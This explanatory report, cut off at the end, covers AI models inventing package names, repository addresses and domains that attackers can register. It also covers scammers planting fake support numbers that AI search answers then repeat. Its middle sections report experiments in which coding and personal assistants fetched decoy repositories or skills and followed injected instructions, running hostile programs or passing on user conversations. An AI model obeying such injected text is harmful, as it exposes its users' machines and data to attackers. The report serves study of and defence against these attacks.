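People who doubt an address can search for it, and so can many coding assistants. The paper provides better evidence about whether assistants check than any of the decoys provide about whether people do, because the researchers recorded whether the assistant searched the web before issuing the clone command.

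One set of tests used three models in an assistant called Cursor CLI and varied the project and the wording of the request. When the assistant searched first, 93.4% of the addresses were correct, but 99.1% were wrong when it did not. The assistant skipped the search in 442 of the 1,381 runs that produced an address, or 32%.

These two groups of runs were not randomly assigned, and a model may be more likely to search for some projects than others. But searching almost certainly explains most of the difference, because the difference is so large and the models remember recent projects so poorly. Searching could not resolve the confusion over one project whose name resembled that of something else, and the models still went wrong on it about half the time with one kind of wording.

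Whether a model searched depended on details of wording that a user would have no reason to think about. With one ordinary wording, Google's Gemini 3 Flash searched in 99% of runs and gave a wrong address in 12%. With another that asked for much the same thing, it searched in 2% and gave a wrong address in 98%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched more often with the second wording than the first. None of the nine wordings that Spira and colleagues tried was safe with every model.

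The product matters as well. Google's own assistant, Gemini CLI, searched in about 15% of 500 runs on the recent projects. In 26% of runs it gave an address that an outsider could have registered, in about 21% it reached some other real repository, and in about 11% it found the right one. In the rest, it gave no usable address. Cursor CLI, running a newer Gemini model, searched far more often and was wrong in fewer than one run in ten. Error rates measured on a model alone, as most of the package rates were, can therefore differ greatly from the risk in a finished product.

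#### Skills

The tests of skills used OpenClaw, a free personal assistant that people run on their own computers and can control through messaging apps, and two related products, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw. All three can install skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace that had more than 56,000 skills. Each skill has a title for people to read and a separate identifier for software to use. The assistant has to work out the identifier from the title, and it made its mistakes at this step.

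The researchers tried to install one of the marketplace's most popular skills ten times with each of four models. None of the 40 attempts installed the right skill, and 38 led to the same unregistered identifier. They then tried 14 skills with a single model, and 127 of 140 attempts led to an identifier that anyone could have claimed. The rate reached 100% for several skills, which is where the paper's "up to 100%" comes from.

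The researchers picked those 14 skills because their names seemed likely to cause trouble, so the overall rate of 91% shows how consistently the mistake recurs with such names and does not apply to the marketplace as a whole. Spira and colleagues also trace part of the problem to ClawHub's own installation guide, which the assistants read before they install anything. The model's provider is therefore not the only possible source of the error, since the marketplace wrote the guide and the assistant's developers chose to rely on it.

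#### From the wrong name to a takeover

To test the whole sequence, the researchers registered wrong names themselves as decoys. They filled the public decoys with copies of the genuine project or skill, so that anyone who arrived by accident would get what they wanted. They added harmful instructions only to copies on their own test machines. They counted how often an agent fetched the decoy and how often it then followed the instructions, such as by running a hostile program or passing on the user's conversation.

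| Product | Runs per test | Fetched the decoy | Completed the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 20 | 35% | 20–25% |
| Cursor CLI | 20 | 85% | 30% |
| Gemini CLI | 20 | 50% | 20–35% |
| Windsurf | 20 | 100% | 65% |
| Copilot Chat | 20 | 35% | 35% |
| Cline | 20 | 55% | 45% |
| OpenClaw | 10 | 80–100% | 40–100% |
| ZeroClaw | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| NanoClaw | 10 | 100% | 100% |

The first six products are coding assistants, which the researchers tested on one repository. The last three are the personal assistants, which they tested on skills. A range means the researchers tested the product more than once, with different models or different kinds of harm.

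The finding that every product failed at least some of the time is secure, but the exact percentages are uncertain. Four successes in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 44%, and ten out of ten with a true rate as low as about 69%. The products also ran different models, so the table is a poor guide to which product is safest. The researchers used wrong names that they had found to recur, so the rates apply when an attacker has chosen such a name and don't measure the risk of an average request.

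These chains begin with an honest error and end with prompt injection. Nobody has tampered with anything the agent reads until it fetches the decoy, which contains text written by an attacker. The agent then treats that text as part of the project the user asked for. Some of the test instructions openly addressed AI agents and would have looked strange to a person, while others resembled ordinary setup instructions and could have fooled a person too. None of the six coding assistants refused either kind because of its content. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Codex did better when it ran OpenClaw. It inspected the skill's code first and sometimes declined to run it, so the hostile program succeeded in only four of the model's ten runs.

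The sequence makes prompt injection easier for the attacker. Usually the attacker has to get the hidden text in front of a particular victim's agent, for example by sending an email, but here the agent fetches the text itself. Spira and colleagues argue that an attacker could use one popular wrong name to recruit many machines into a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one person's control. They did not build a botnet, and their experiments can't show how many users a real attacker would reach.

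The marketplace ClawHub told the researchers that registering a name is not enough for an attack, because it scans uploads and blocks malicious ones. The objection is fair, since the experiment never put the harmful instructions on GitHub or ClawHub and so did not test that scanning. The researchers answer that others have bypassed such scanning with simple techniques, and that a separate study found 824 malicious skills on ClawHub. Some attacks would therefore probably get through, though not at the rates in the table.

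Most of the other companies that replied regarded the problem as outside their responsibility, or at least outside their reward schemes for reported flaws. GitHub answered that people are supposed to be able to create repositories under any available name, and that the risk comes from models and agents. Anthropic answered that its scheme excludes invented names and that the tested products belonged to other companies. Cursor's scheme excludes prompt injection. OpenClaw's maintainers think that someone who installs a skill has chosen to trust it, but the user in this case asked for a different skill. A company may still act on a report that doesn't qualify for a reward. Google passed the report to a product team, Cline said it would consider warnings, and ClawHub was looking at reserving the riskiest names.

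### When no person stands between the error and the action

A programmer who gets an install command from a chatbot has to copy it, so they at least see the package name. They may recognise that it is wrong, look it up, or put the task off. Nobody knows how often people do any of these things, but an agent's user doesn't get the same opportunities unless somebody builds them in. The user asks for a project, and the agent chooses the address, fetches the files and may start running them before the user has read anything.

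Asking the user for approval restores some protection, but perhaps not much. Cursor, Windsurf and Copilot Chat generally needed another message from the user before they read the harmful instructions, but an innocent question about how to run the project was enough. The user had no reason to be suspicious, because the project had the right name and only the owner's account was wrong. Spira and colleagues think that relying on human supervision is increasingly impractical as agents become more independent. Their results also suggest that people can only catch an error if the product shows it to them.

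Agents also behave more uniformly than people. Two programmers who receive the same wrong command may do different things with it, and one may warn the other. Thousands of copies of one assistant, with the same model and settings, are likely to make the same mistake and then respond to it in much the same way. An opportunist can test that behaviour in advance on their own copy, but can't test how strangers will behave.

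The same uniformity could help the defence. A company can't make all its customers look up every unfamiliar name, but it can make its product do so every time. The gap between 93.4% and 0.9% correct in the Cursor CLI tests suggests how much this could help with recent projects. The company that builds the product decides whether it searches, and at present that can depend on how a user phrases a request.

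Agents also change who does what in a three-party harm chain. When a person pastes a model's mistaken command into a terminal, the model has made the error and the person relies on it. When an agent invents an address and clones the repository there, the same product does both. The user only asked for something real, which makes it harder to argue that they should have checked.

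## What monitoring shows about who registers the wrong names

In the agent experiments, the researchers registered the wrong names themselves. Monitoring can partly show whether opportunists do the same, because registering a name leaves a public record. Package registries usually show when a package first appeared, and domain records give the day someone bought a domain. Researchers can save the names that models invent, wait a few months and see which ones somebody has taken. In 2026, Churilov did this for packages and Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, did it for web domains, and they reached very different conclusions.

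### A list that became public by accident

On 29 April 2026, Churilov sent PyPI's security team and Socket the names that all five models in his study had invented. He meant to keep the list private while they reviewed it, but a day later it went by mistake into his public code repository, and from there into an open research archive. He found the mistake in July, but the list stayed in the repository's history and in the archive until 7 November. Some of the names had also appeared in earlier versions of his paper.

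The mistake made it possible to test whether publishing invented names helps opportunists. If it does, they should have registered the published names more often than the ones Churilov had not published. After his corrections, there were 104 published names and 2,178 unpublished ones. He chose the groups, the definitions and the main test before he checked the registries, though the only evidence for the date of that plan is his own records.

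Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names. These were one of the 104 published names (1.0%) and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones (1.1%). The published name was registered after 47 days, and the unpublished ones after a median of 89 days.

This simple comparison isn't quite fair, because the published names were the ones that all five models invented. For the main test, Churilov compared them with unpublished names that exactly four of the five models had invented, and matched the two groups by length and frequency. In the matched groups, none of the 87 published names had been registered, compared with two of the 101 unpublished names.

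So the experiment found no sign that publication mattered, but it could have missed a substantial effect. Its 95% confidence interval allows an increase of up to 2.5 percentage points, which would more than triple the starting rate of about 1%. Churilov calculates that, with groups this small, the experiment could reliably detect only a rise from 1% to about 10.5% or more.

The list was also a weak test of whether publishing invented names leads people to register them. The archived copy had only 20 downloads, and nobody knows whether any were by someone looking for names to exploit. PyPI's rules also stopped outsiders from registering many of the published names. If those rules block fewer of the rarer, unpublished names, comparing the two groups could hide a real effect of publication. The result therefore doesn't justify publishing such lists. Churilov's current version prints no invented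 name that an outsider could register.

### Who took the 25 names

Someone who registers an invented name may not know that a model invented it. One of the 25 registrations carried malware. npm had replaced that package with a placeholder, and OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages, had a record of it dated after Churilov's tests. Another was an empty package whose publisher described it as a name reservation. A third, the only one registered under a published name, was also empty apart from the file that describes the package. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22, so between 1 and 23 of the packages were malicious.

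Most of the 22 could be ordinary projects. Programmers publish new packages all the time, and they could easily choose the same plausible names that a model invents. To distinguish ordinary projects from slopsquatting, a researcher would need to know how often people register equally sensible names that no model invents. Churilov had no such comparison group, so his 1% is not a rate of slopsquatting.

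His count of 25 could also miss some malware. When PyPI removes a malicious package, its creation date disappears too, and Churilov classed such names as unknown instead of counting them as new registrations.

Even so, the registrations don't look like the work of people who query models systematically. Such people would presumably prefer the names that all five models invent, since those reach the most users, but people registered these no more often than other invented names. Cost is unlikely to be the reason, since Churilov's survey cost about $1,160 in model fees and publishing a package is free. PyPI's blocking rules may be part of the reason.

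### Names that had already hosted malware

Churilov also found that the models suggested at least 23 names under which somebody had published malware before his tests, 13 on npm and ten on PyPI. The registries had already removed all of these packages. On npm, a placeholder now occupies each of the 13 names, so a programmer who installs one gets the placeholder instead of the malware.

Churilov's data can't show whether squatters have been collecting models' mistakes for years. Squatters and models may favour the same obvious names, and models may also have learned some of the names from pages that mentioned the packages while they were live, or from warnings about them afterwards.

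Not every package in the malware records comes from a criminal. According to OpenSourceMalware, a site that tracks such packages, bug bounty researchers published between 25 and 41% of the malicious packages that entered OSV from October 2024 to January 2025. SecurityWeek covered a case in which npm packages seemed designed to collect data from employees of Cursor, the company behind the coding assistant. The security firm Snyk then explained that it had published them for research on dependency confusion. Researchers could also have published some of the 23 older packages, and even the one malicious registration from 2026.

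### Unit 42's watch list of domains

Unit 42's report of June 2026 covers far more names. An automated system sent 685,339 prompts about 913 brands to two small, cheap models, whose answers contained 2.1 million distinct web addresses. Threat databases had already flagged 13,229 of these (0.61%) as malicious. Another 809,455 did not lead to a working site. From those, Unit 42 derived about 250,000 unregistered domains that an opportunist could buy.

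The figure of 250,000 is hard to reconcile with Unit 42's breakdown. Unit 42 classes only about 87,630 of the dead addresses as having an unregistered main domain. The rest were invented pages or subdomains on domains that somebody already owned. Each address has only one main domain, so the number of domains available to register was probably well below 250,000.

The 13,229 malicious addresses show that models sometimes send people to dangerous sites, but not that the sites' owners got the idea for the addresses from a model. A model could, for example, repeat the address of a real site that criminals later took over.

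Unit 42 monitored the unregistered domains for new registrations. On 8 March 2026, the models produced 13 addresses on a domain resembling that of a national postal service's online marketplace. Both models did so, including at the setting that makes their answers most predictable. Twenty-three days later, somebody registered the domain and opened a fake shop there that collected card details and identity documents. Unit 42 found a project folder from an AI coding assistant among the site's files. The attacker had used the assistant to copy the real shop's pages and write the fake shop's software.

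In a second case, involving another postal service, the models produced a domain ending in "post-app" on 18 February, and somebody registered it 51 days later, on 10 April. The site copied the postal service's branding and offered visitors a malicious Android app.

In the third case, the registration came first. On 1 April 2025, somebody registered a domain imitating a large bank in the United Arab Emirates and used it to steal login details. Unit 42's models produced the same domain 11 months later. The report also lists domains imitating two betting companies and a European bank. One person or group registered the two betting domains within 18 minutes of each other, and somebody re-registered the one imitating the European bank.

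### Whether the criminals needed a model

Unit 42 concludes that the attacker and the models reached the postal marketplace domain by "the same mechanism", a model's predictable mistake. The attacker's use of the coding assistant is weak evidence for this, because Unit 42 reports that the attacker used it to build the site but does not report that the attacker asked it for a domain name.

Phishers hardly need a model's help to put a brand's name next to "app", "login" or "business", as in several of these domains. The UAE bank case shows this best, because the criminal chose the name long before the models produced it in Unit 42's tests. If criminals and models "independently converged" on the name, as Unit 42 writes, then the criminal didn't use the model's mistake, yet Unit 42 treats the case as confirmation of its theory. Models learn from human writing, so they are likely to come up with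 some of the same names as people. The same explanation works for the postal cases, where the models happened to produce the names first.

Unit 42 also argues that the models can't have learned the malicious domains in training, because both models came out before anybody registered them. The bank's domain is an exception, since one of the models dates from June 2025. The argument holds for the other domains, but it doesn't show whether the criminals got the names from the models.

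A base rate would help to settle this. Criminals register many lookalike domains for well-known brands, so any list of tens of thousands of plausible lookalikes will include some of them. Unit 42 does not report how many domains on its watch list were registered, or how many of those were malicious. The published cases are examples, so they can't be used to calculate a meaningful rate. Unit 42 also did not test whether a list of the same size made by a simple rule, such as adding common words to brand names, would have predicted as many phishing sites.

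The report doesn't identify anyone who reached one of these sites through an AI answer, either. A fake postal site is useful to a phisher even if no chatbot mentions it, because the phisher can send the link by text message or buy advertisements. Palo Alto Networks sells products that block such domains and advertises them in the report. That is a reason to be wary of the company's statement that adversaries are "actively weaponizing" invented domains, though it doesn't make the data wrong.

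Others have repeated the claim in stronger form. *AI-Hallucinated Domains Enable New Cyberattacks via Phantom Squatting*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's public incident monitor, classes Unit 42's findings as an incident in which harm has already happened, because criminals had built and used phishing kits. They had, but the harm counts as an AI incident only if an AI answer contributed to it.

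Churilov's 1% and Unit 42's "actively weaponizing" can both be accurate. Churilov knows how many names he watched but can confirm only one malicious registration, while Unit 42 can confirm several but doesn't publish the rate. Domains may also differ from packages, since a phisher can profit from a good lookalike domain even if no AI user visits it. People clearly do sometimes register names that models also invent, in some cases for harmful purposes, but neither study shows that they did it because of the models.

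### Packages reported as slopsquatting

Writers on slopsquatting most readily cite the malicious package "unused-imports", whose name resembles that of a real npm package, eslint-plugin-unused-imports, which helps programmers tidy their code. Koi Security found it in October 2025 among 126 malicious packages with more than 86,000 downloads in total, a campaign it named PhantomRaven. The packages looked empty, but installing one fetched code from the operator's server, and that code collected email addresses and details of the machine. Koi stated that the campaign exploited names AI models had invented and that victims had followed AI recommendations. It published no test in which a model produced any of the names, and no evidence of what had led victims to the packages.

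People could have made the same mistake without an AI model. Many of the campaign's package names, such as "unused-imports", are real names with the prefix left out. Misal and Raj (2026), in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, documented 88 further packages for the security firm Endor Labs. They too call the campaign slopsquatting, but they describe some of the names as a bet that developers will omit the prefix. Other names rely on dependency confusion, which doesn't require an error by a model. In May, Microsoft (2026) reported another npm campaign that used dependency confusion.

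The operator's motive is also in doubt. Misal and Raj attribute all the waves, including the one with "unused-imports", to a single operator. In March 2026, the packages' author told Endor Labs that the packages were security research, meant to show companies that they were vulnerable and perhaps to earn bug bounties. Endor Labs softened its wording and noted that the code did not appear to have taken any passwords or other secrets. It had earlier given good reasons to doubt that this was normal research, since the packages collected far more data than a test requires, contained no mention of research, and came from a changing set of accounts. Even if the packages were research, they took data from people who had not agreed to it.

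*What is Slopsquatting?*, Durnas's article for the security firm Aikido, is more cautious than Koi. "Unused-imports" still had 233 downloads a week in early February 2026, and Durnas lists several possible causes, including AI recommendations, old documentation and other packages that depend on it. She thinks slopsquatting is probably happening but writes that "we can't prove what the attackers intend with the names".

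The origin of "react-codeshift" is much clearer, and no opportunist registered the name. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen, who also works for Aikido, traced it to one change to a GitHub project in October 2025, which added 47 AI-written skills for coding agents. At least two of them included a command to run react-codeshift, which did not exist. The name looks like a blend of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Other people copied the project, and by January 2026 the wrong command was in 237 repositories. Eriksen registered the name on 14 January with an empty package before anyone else could.

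Eriksen then tracked the downloads. In his experience, an unused package gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day, from mirrors and scanners, and none afterwards. React-codeshift had about 74 on the first day and then one to four a day. These later downloads are better evidence of real use than Lanyado's 30,000, because Eriksen published the background traffic he compared them with. He attributes them to agents following the skill files, which is likely, though download counts don't distinguish agents from people. The case also shows that a mistake can spread without the model repeating it, since the model made this one once and people copied the file.

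People write such instructions too. Eriksen says in *npx Confusion* that his research began when he found an instruction in a database tool's own documentation to run a package that did not exist. An opportunist who collects wrong names from public documents will find some written by models and some by people, and may not know or care which is which.

In another case, malware entered a real project with an AI model's involvement, but the model had not invented the package's name. Pezo's *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* describes a malicious npm package, @validate-sdk/v2, that posed as a tool for checking data. It entered a cryptocurrency trading project on 28 February 2026, in a change that Anthropic's Claude Opus had co-written, and gave attackers access to users' wallets. According to The Hacker News (2026), another package in the project depended on it, so someone reading only the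 project's own list of packages could have overlooked it. The co-author credit shows that the model took part in the change, but not whether the model or a person chose the package.

Some reports use the word "slopsquatting" with even less support. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* describes a large and certainly malicious campaign from August 2026, but it acknowledges that the package names may be randomly generated and doesn't compare any of them with a model's answers. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks*, which MeriTalk dates to 29 July 2026 and AWS revised on 11 August, can also give the wrong impression. It calls slopsquatting an emerging technique but gives no example, and the group it describes got into three of the four packages it discusses by deceiving their maintainers.

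The table sets out how much of the chain the published evidence establishes in each case.

| Name | Model's error | Who took the name | Reliance on an AI answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious npm package in Churilov's data | Shown in tests | Unknown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Postal marketplace domain | Shown, with prompts built to provoke errors | A phisher | Not shown | Not shown |
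| Postal app domain | Shown, with prompts built to provoke errors | A distributor of malware | Not shown | Not shown |
| UAE bank domain | Shown, but 11 months after registration | A phisher | Not shown | Not shown |
| unused-imports | Not shown | A self-described researcher | Not shown | Data taken from machines |
| react-codeshift | Very likely | Eriksen, to protect users | Likely, through copied files | None |
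| @validate-sdk/v2 | Unclear who chose the package | Operators of a malware campaign | Possible | Wallets exposed |

### What would prove that an opportunist used a model's error

The most direct proof would be the opportunist's own records. Unit 42 came close to having these in the postal marketplace case, where it had logs of the attacker's work with the coding assistant. If the logs had shown the attacker asking for likely web addresses, and the attacker had then registered one, that would have been convincing, as would a seized computer or a confession.

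Without such records, researchers could match invented names with equally plausible names that no model produces, and compare how often people register each group over a year. If people registered the invented names clearly more often, models would be the likely reason. With about 1% of names registered in six months, such a study would need thousands of names in each group to detect even a doubling. Timing could provide further evidence. If a new model invents names that older models never produced, a cluster of registrations of those names soon after its release would be hard to attribute to chance.

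Evidence about the opportunist would not prove that an AI model's answer led the victim to the wrong name. A phishing site's visitor logs sometimes show which website or app sent a person there, and a coding assistant's history may contain the answer that led to an installation. Investigators would have to collect these records soon, before the operator takes down the site or the user deletes the conversation.

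## Case reports of fake support numbers and poisoned AI answers

Churilov and Unit 42 found people who had registered names that models invent, but no victim who had followed an AI answer to one. By contrast, several people have described getting a fake support number from an AI answer and reaching a scammer, though nobody knows how often this happens. In these cases, scammers plant content containing a number they already control, and a model then repeats it.

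### The Royal Caribbean case

The best-documented victim is Alex Rivlin, who runs a real estate company in Las Vegas. In the summer of 2025 he wanted to book a shuttle to a cruise ship but could not find a phone number in the cruise line's app. According to Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray*, he searched Google for "royal caribbean customer service phone number 24 hours usa". The Washington Post's *Google's AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025) reports what happened next.

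Rivlin said he took the number from Google's AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google shows with some search results. The man who answered knew what the shuttles in Venice cost and where they stopped, and he answered questions about fees plausibly. After the man offered to waive the shuttle fee, Rivlin agreed to pay $768 and gave his card details. Rivlin became suspicious when he saw an unfamiliar company name on the charge. Two fraudulent charges appeared the next day, so he cancelled the card and got the charges reversed.

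The first link depends on Rivlin's own account, because AI answers vary and nobody can retrieve the one he saw. But the Post's reporter and Mike Blumenthal, a consumer search analyst, found that both Google and ChatGPT gave the same planted number for other cruise lines, including Disney and Princess. This makes Rivlin's account much more credible.

Later summaries of the case are less precise. The AI Incident Database's *Google AI Overviews and ChatGPT Reportedly Cited Fraudulent Cruise Hotline* gives the loss as $768 in fraudulent charges. In the Post's account, $768 was the price Rivlin agreed to on the phone, and the two bogus charges came afterwards.

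### Other callers

Most of the other reports offer much less evidence. Android Central relays a Reddit user's account of a friend who searched for the customer care number of Swiggy, an Indian delivery company, because an order from its grocery service, Instamart, had gone missing. The person who answered asked the friend to share their screen and accept a payment request. The friend later learned that Swiggy Instamart has no support phone line, only chat.

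Android Authority's *Think twice about using numbers supplied by Google's AI Overviews* (2025) adds two airline reports, also from Reddit. One user asked Google how to correct a misspelled name on a Southwest ticket and got a phone number. The user said the people running it try to charge hundreds of dollars for the change. Another user got a scam number for British Airways, reported it, and found three months later that Google had fixed the answer. Seer Interactive's *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time* cites another Reddit post, which shows ChatGPT giving a scam number for Chase Bank.

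A Reddit user trying to contact United Airlines called a number that Google's AI gave them, but hung up because a person answered at once, without a recorded menu. *Engine Fault*, Woodard's (2025) investigation for the security firm Cyjax, matched the number to one in a campaign of fake airline pages, which makes this post stronger evidence than the others.

*Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) gives the most detailed account from 2026. Marcia Hannon was arranging flights from Boston to Geneva for six travellers in their 70s and 80s when Swiss International Air Lines changed one of the flights. The phone number on the tickets did not work. She tried the chat on the airline's website, where 47 people were ahead of her, and after more than an hour her place in the queue had not moved. She then called a number that Google displayed,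 and someone answered immediately. The supposed agent emailed her a card authorisation form with the Swiss logo, which she signed. Moments later, American Express notified her of a $4,500 charge from an online marketplace unconnected to the airline. American Express had already flagged the charge as suspicious and stopped it.

Hannon's case is good evidence of the scam, but it may not have involved an AI model, because "a number that Google displayed" could mean an AI answer or an ordinary listing. Couch-Friedman, a consumer advocate, does report that Google's AI Overview and its chat-style search, AI Mode, present scam numbers as the official lines of many large travel companies. She regularly helps travellers who have lost thousands of dollars after calling a number from Google, and says banks refund such payments less often than they used to.

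| Company | Source of the number | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Caribbean | Google AI Overview | Two fraudulent charges, later reversed | The victim, plus a newspaper's checks |
| Swiggy Instamart | Google AI Overview | Scammer asked for screen sharing and a payment | One post about a friend |
| Southwest | Google AI Overview | Poster warned of charges of hundreds of dollars | One post |
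| British Airways | Google AI Overview | Scam number, later corrected | One post |
| United | Google's AI | Caller hung up | One post, plus a match to a known campaign |
| Chase | ChatGPT | Scam number shown | One post |
| Swiss | Google, AI or ordinary result | $4,500 charge, which the card company stopped | The victim, through a consumer advocate |

Nobody in the table is known to have permanently lost money, but that is probably weak evidence about victims in general. People who catch a fraud in time may be more willing to talk about it than people who lose their savings, and victims who never work out where the number came from will not appear in a list like this.

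In three of the cases, gaps in the company's customer support gave the scammer an opportunity. The Swiggy customer was looking for a phone line that did not exist. Rivlin looked in the app and Hannon tried both the phone and the chat before they turned to Google, so the usual advice to "go to the company's own website" would have helped them less than one might expect.

### Why a planted number surfaces

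An AI search product is likely to repeat a support number if many of the pages it retrieves list the same one. The Post describes scammers claiming on review sites and message boards that a number they control is a company's support line, until the claim is common enough for Google to pick up.

In Cyjax's investigation, Woodard found 154 pages posing as support pages for 14 airlines, including KLM, Delta and Lufthansa. All of them listed the same phone number and were hosted on the same free service. Someone who compared five of the pages would have found the same number on each, but this agreement would have been weak evidence that the number was genuine, because a single operator had probably written them all.

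Scammers also exploit the reputation of other people's websites by planting fake support numbers there without the owners' knowledge. In *SEO Poisoning Is Abusing LLMs* (July 2025), the security firm ZeroFox described files with fake customer service numbers on government and university sites, with matching text on public forums. Graphika's investigation of the fake Apple Pay line found such files on 14 websites that scammers had probably broken into, including those of local governments and universities. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that even after a site deletes a planted post, copies in web archives can still supply the false number to AI products.

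On an ordinary results page, a reader might wonder why a museum's website offers help with airline refunds. An AI answer can present the number as the airline's own and show the museum's site only as a link, which the reader may never open. In the Apple Pay case, Graphika found that the AI Overview had placed the scammer's number among legitimate advice, which made the number look even more trustworthy. Some of the people searching wanted to report a fraud they had already suffered, and they were probably not inclined to examine links.

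When few pages address a question, one false page may be enough to mislead an AI answer. ProPublica came across a website for an oil storage company that claimed to have terminals around the world and more than 850 employees. The company was legally registered, but nearly everything on the site appeared to be fictional, and Google's AI Overview repeated the site's claims as fact. Nobody is known to have lost money, and the reporters never found out what the site was for.

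### Whether the scammers are aiming at AI

In December 2025 the security company Aurascape reported what it believed was the first real-world campaign to plant fake airline support numbers for AI products to find. Its researchers asked an AI assistant, which Gizmodo identifies as Perplexity, for Emirates' official reservations number, and it gave a scam number that it called official. It gave the same number when asked about booking a British Airways flight. Google's AI Overview listed several fraudulent numbers for Emirates, with instructions for booking. Some answers that contained the airline's real number still drew on pages with fake ones.

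ZeroFox had reported much the same pattern five months before Aurascape did. Aurascape also makes the broader claim that scammers now write their pages specifically for AI products. That may be true of some campaigns, but it can't explain them all, because Graphika traced the fake Apple Pay number through near-identical scams back to November 2016, years before search engines had AI summaries. Those scammers were writing for ordinary search, and the AI Overview later drew on their work.

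A planted support number works whether a person or a model finds it, even if the scammer never had AI in mind.

However, manipulation may work better when the material is written for AI. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* cites a Fudan University study in which AI search engines filtered out 99.78% of traditional attempts to manipulate search results. Material written specifically for AI retrieval doubled the rate at which manipulated content reached the answers. The doubled rate is still low, but the largest products answer so many questions that it can affect many people.

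Gizmodo tried to reproduce Aurascape's result and could not. Perplexity declined to give any number for Emirates, warned that many of those online belonged to third-party agencies, and sent the reporter to the airline's own website. Perplexity may have changed its product after Aurascape's report, or its answers may vary from one attempt to the next.

The warning about agencies suggests that victims may be hard to count. The researchers in the Globes report say they have detected active attacks on 374 brands. They describe call centres that offer to do what the customer wants but charge far more than the company would. A caller who pays $200 for a free name correction and gets it may never learn that anything was wrong.

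### Planted code and fake login pages

Planted content can also reach programmers. Netcraft found a fake programming interface for Solana, a blockchain on which people trade cryptocurrency. Code that used the interface sent its payments to the attacker's wallet. The attacker had promoted the interface with tutorials, forum answers and dozens of GitHub projects, under accounts with convincing histories. At least five developers had copied the malicious code into their own public projects.

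Netcraft describes the campaign as an attempt to poison AI coding assistants, and some of the five projects showed signs that their developers had used such tools, including Cursor. This is weak evidence at best that an assistant recommended the code, because a developer who uses Cursor may still find a library through a tutorial or a GitHub search, and convincing accounts deceive people as well as models. Netcraft did not publish any assistant's answer that recommended the fake interface. The case therefore shows that someone planted the code and five people trusted it, but not that they relied on a model.

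For login pages, by contrast, the wrong answer is on record but no victim is. In 2025, Perplexity put a clone of the Wells Fargo login page first, above the bank's real site. Netcraft attributes the ranking to AI rather than ordinary search manipulation, but gives no evidence that distinguishes the two. A year later, Netcraft found Microsoft's Copilot giving another imitation of the Wells Fargo login page as its first link.

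The Copilot answer comes from a larger test in June 2026, in which Netcraft asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity login questions about several of the world's largest banks and shops. About 49 of the 2,905 answers (1.7%) contained a malicious link. Of the 20,706 links in those answers, 0.28% were malicious, and Perplexity returned the most.

The 1.7% can't be compared directly with the 34% in Netcraft's 2025 test, which was a share of distinct domains, not of answers. The earlier test also used models without web search, while the later one used products that search. That difference, rather than any change over the year, may explain why Netcraft concludes that the danger has moved from invented domains to real malicious sites. The 1.7% also doesn't measure the share of users an AI product would send to a phishing page, because an average answer contained seven links and a malicious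 one could be anywhere among them.

### How many phone numbers are wrong

Seer Interactive, a digital marketing agency, has published the most widely applicable figure on the phone numbers AI products give. It put 178 questions, such as what Chase Bank's phone number is, to seven AI products, which gave a number 91% of the time. Seer then checked whether each number appeared on the brand's own customer service pages. 64% did, and the headline figure was the 36% that did not.

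A number that Seer counted as wrong was not necessarily a scam. Large companies have many phone numbers, and a genuine one for another department or country would fail the check. Seer gives the example of the hotel group IHG, for which different sources gave different numbers that may all reach the company. Only 27% of the numbers matched the brand's business profile on Google, another of Seer's measures, but this mostly shows that such profiles list different lines. Seer did not report how many of the numbers belonged to scammers.

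The figures for individual products are also hard to reconcile with the overall figure of 64%. Seer puts ChatGPT lowest, at 68% accurate, and Gemini highest, at 89%. The average for the seven products can't be lower than the lowest score, so the 64% must come from a different measure or a different set of answers. Seer also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells services that help brands shape how they appear in AI answers.

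When an answer cited a source, the cited page contained the support number 93% of the time, so the products were mostly copying numbers rather than inventing them. Third parties, such as directories and complaint sites, owned 59% of the cited sources. Many of those sites publish what users write, so a scammer can post there too.

An audit by a group with no commercial interest in the results would help. The British consumer group Which? tested six AI tools under controlled conditions and found inaccurate and risky advice, but its 40 questions covered subjects such as personal finance, law and travel problems. In a comparable test of support numbers, testers would need to call the numbers or trace their owners to tell scams from out-of-date listings.

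Fraud statistics could fill the gap only if the agency that collects them recorded where each victim found the number. A broad category for impersonated businesses would combine cases that began with an AI answer and cases that began with an ordinary search result, an advertisement or a text message. Even a well-designed form would depend on victims' memories, and many people would be able to say only that they found the number on Google. Investigators would also need to know how many people looked up a support line and reached the right company. Without that figure, they couldn't tell whether a thousand reported cases meant the danger was common or very rare.

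### What Google and OpenAI answered

After the Rivlin case, Google told the Post that AI Overviews and its ordinary results effectively direct people to official support information for common types of searches. It said it had "taken action" on several of the fake numbers and was working on improvements for "rarer queries like these". ProPublica got a similar answer about the fictional oil company, which was that there may be no high-quality page to find for uncommon searches.

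That explanation fits an obscure oil company better than it fits Royal Caribbean. Rivlin's exact wording may be rare, but people often want to call a large cruise line, and Royal Caribbean told the Post that it shows its number on its websites, apps and invoices. Google published no error rate for support numbers with its statement, so nobody outside the company can check how accurate its results are for common searches.

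OpenAI told the Post that many of the pages behind ChatGPT's wrong cruise number seemed to be gone, and that its answers can take time to update after a site removes abusive content. Correcting the number therefore depends partly on each host finding and deleting the planted page.

The researchers in the Globes report had less success. Google told them that misleading AI output is "out of scope" for its security flaw rewards programme. OpenAI closed their report as "not reproducible", on the grounds that a model's answers vary from one query to the next. Variation is a poor reason to dismiss such a report. If a product gives a scam number in one answer out of 50, a tester who asks ten times has about an 82% chance of never seeing it, yet 2% of customers who ask will get it.

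### Whether this is a model error at all

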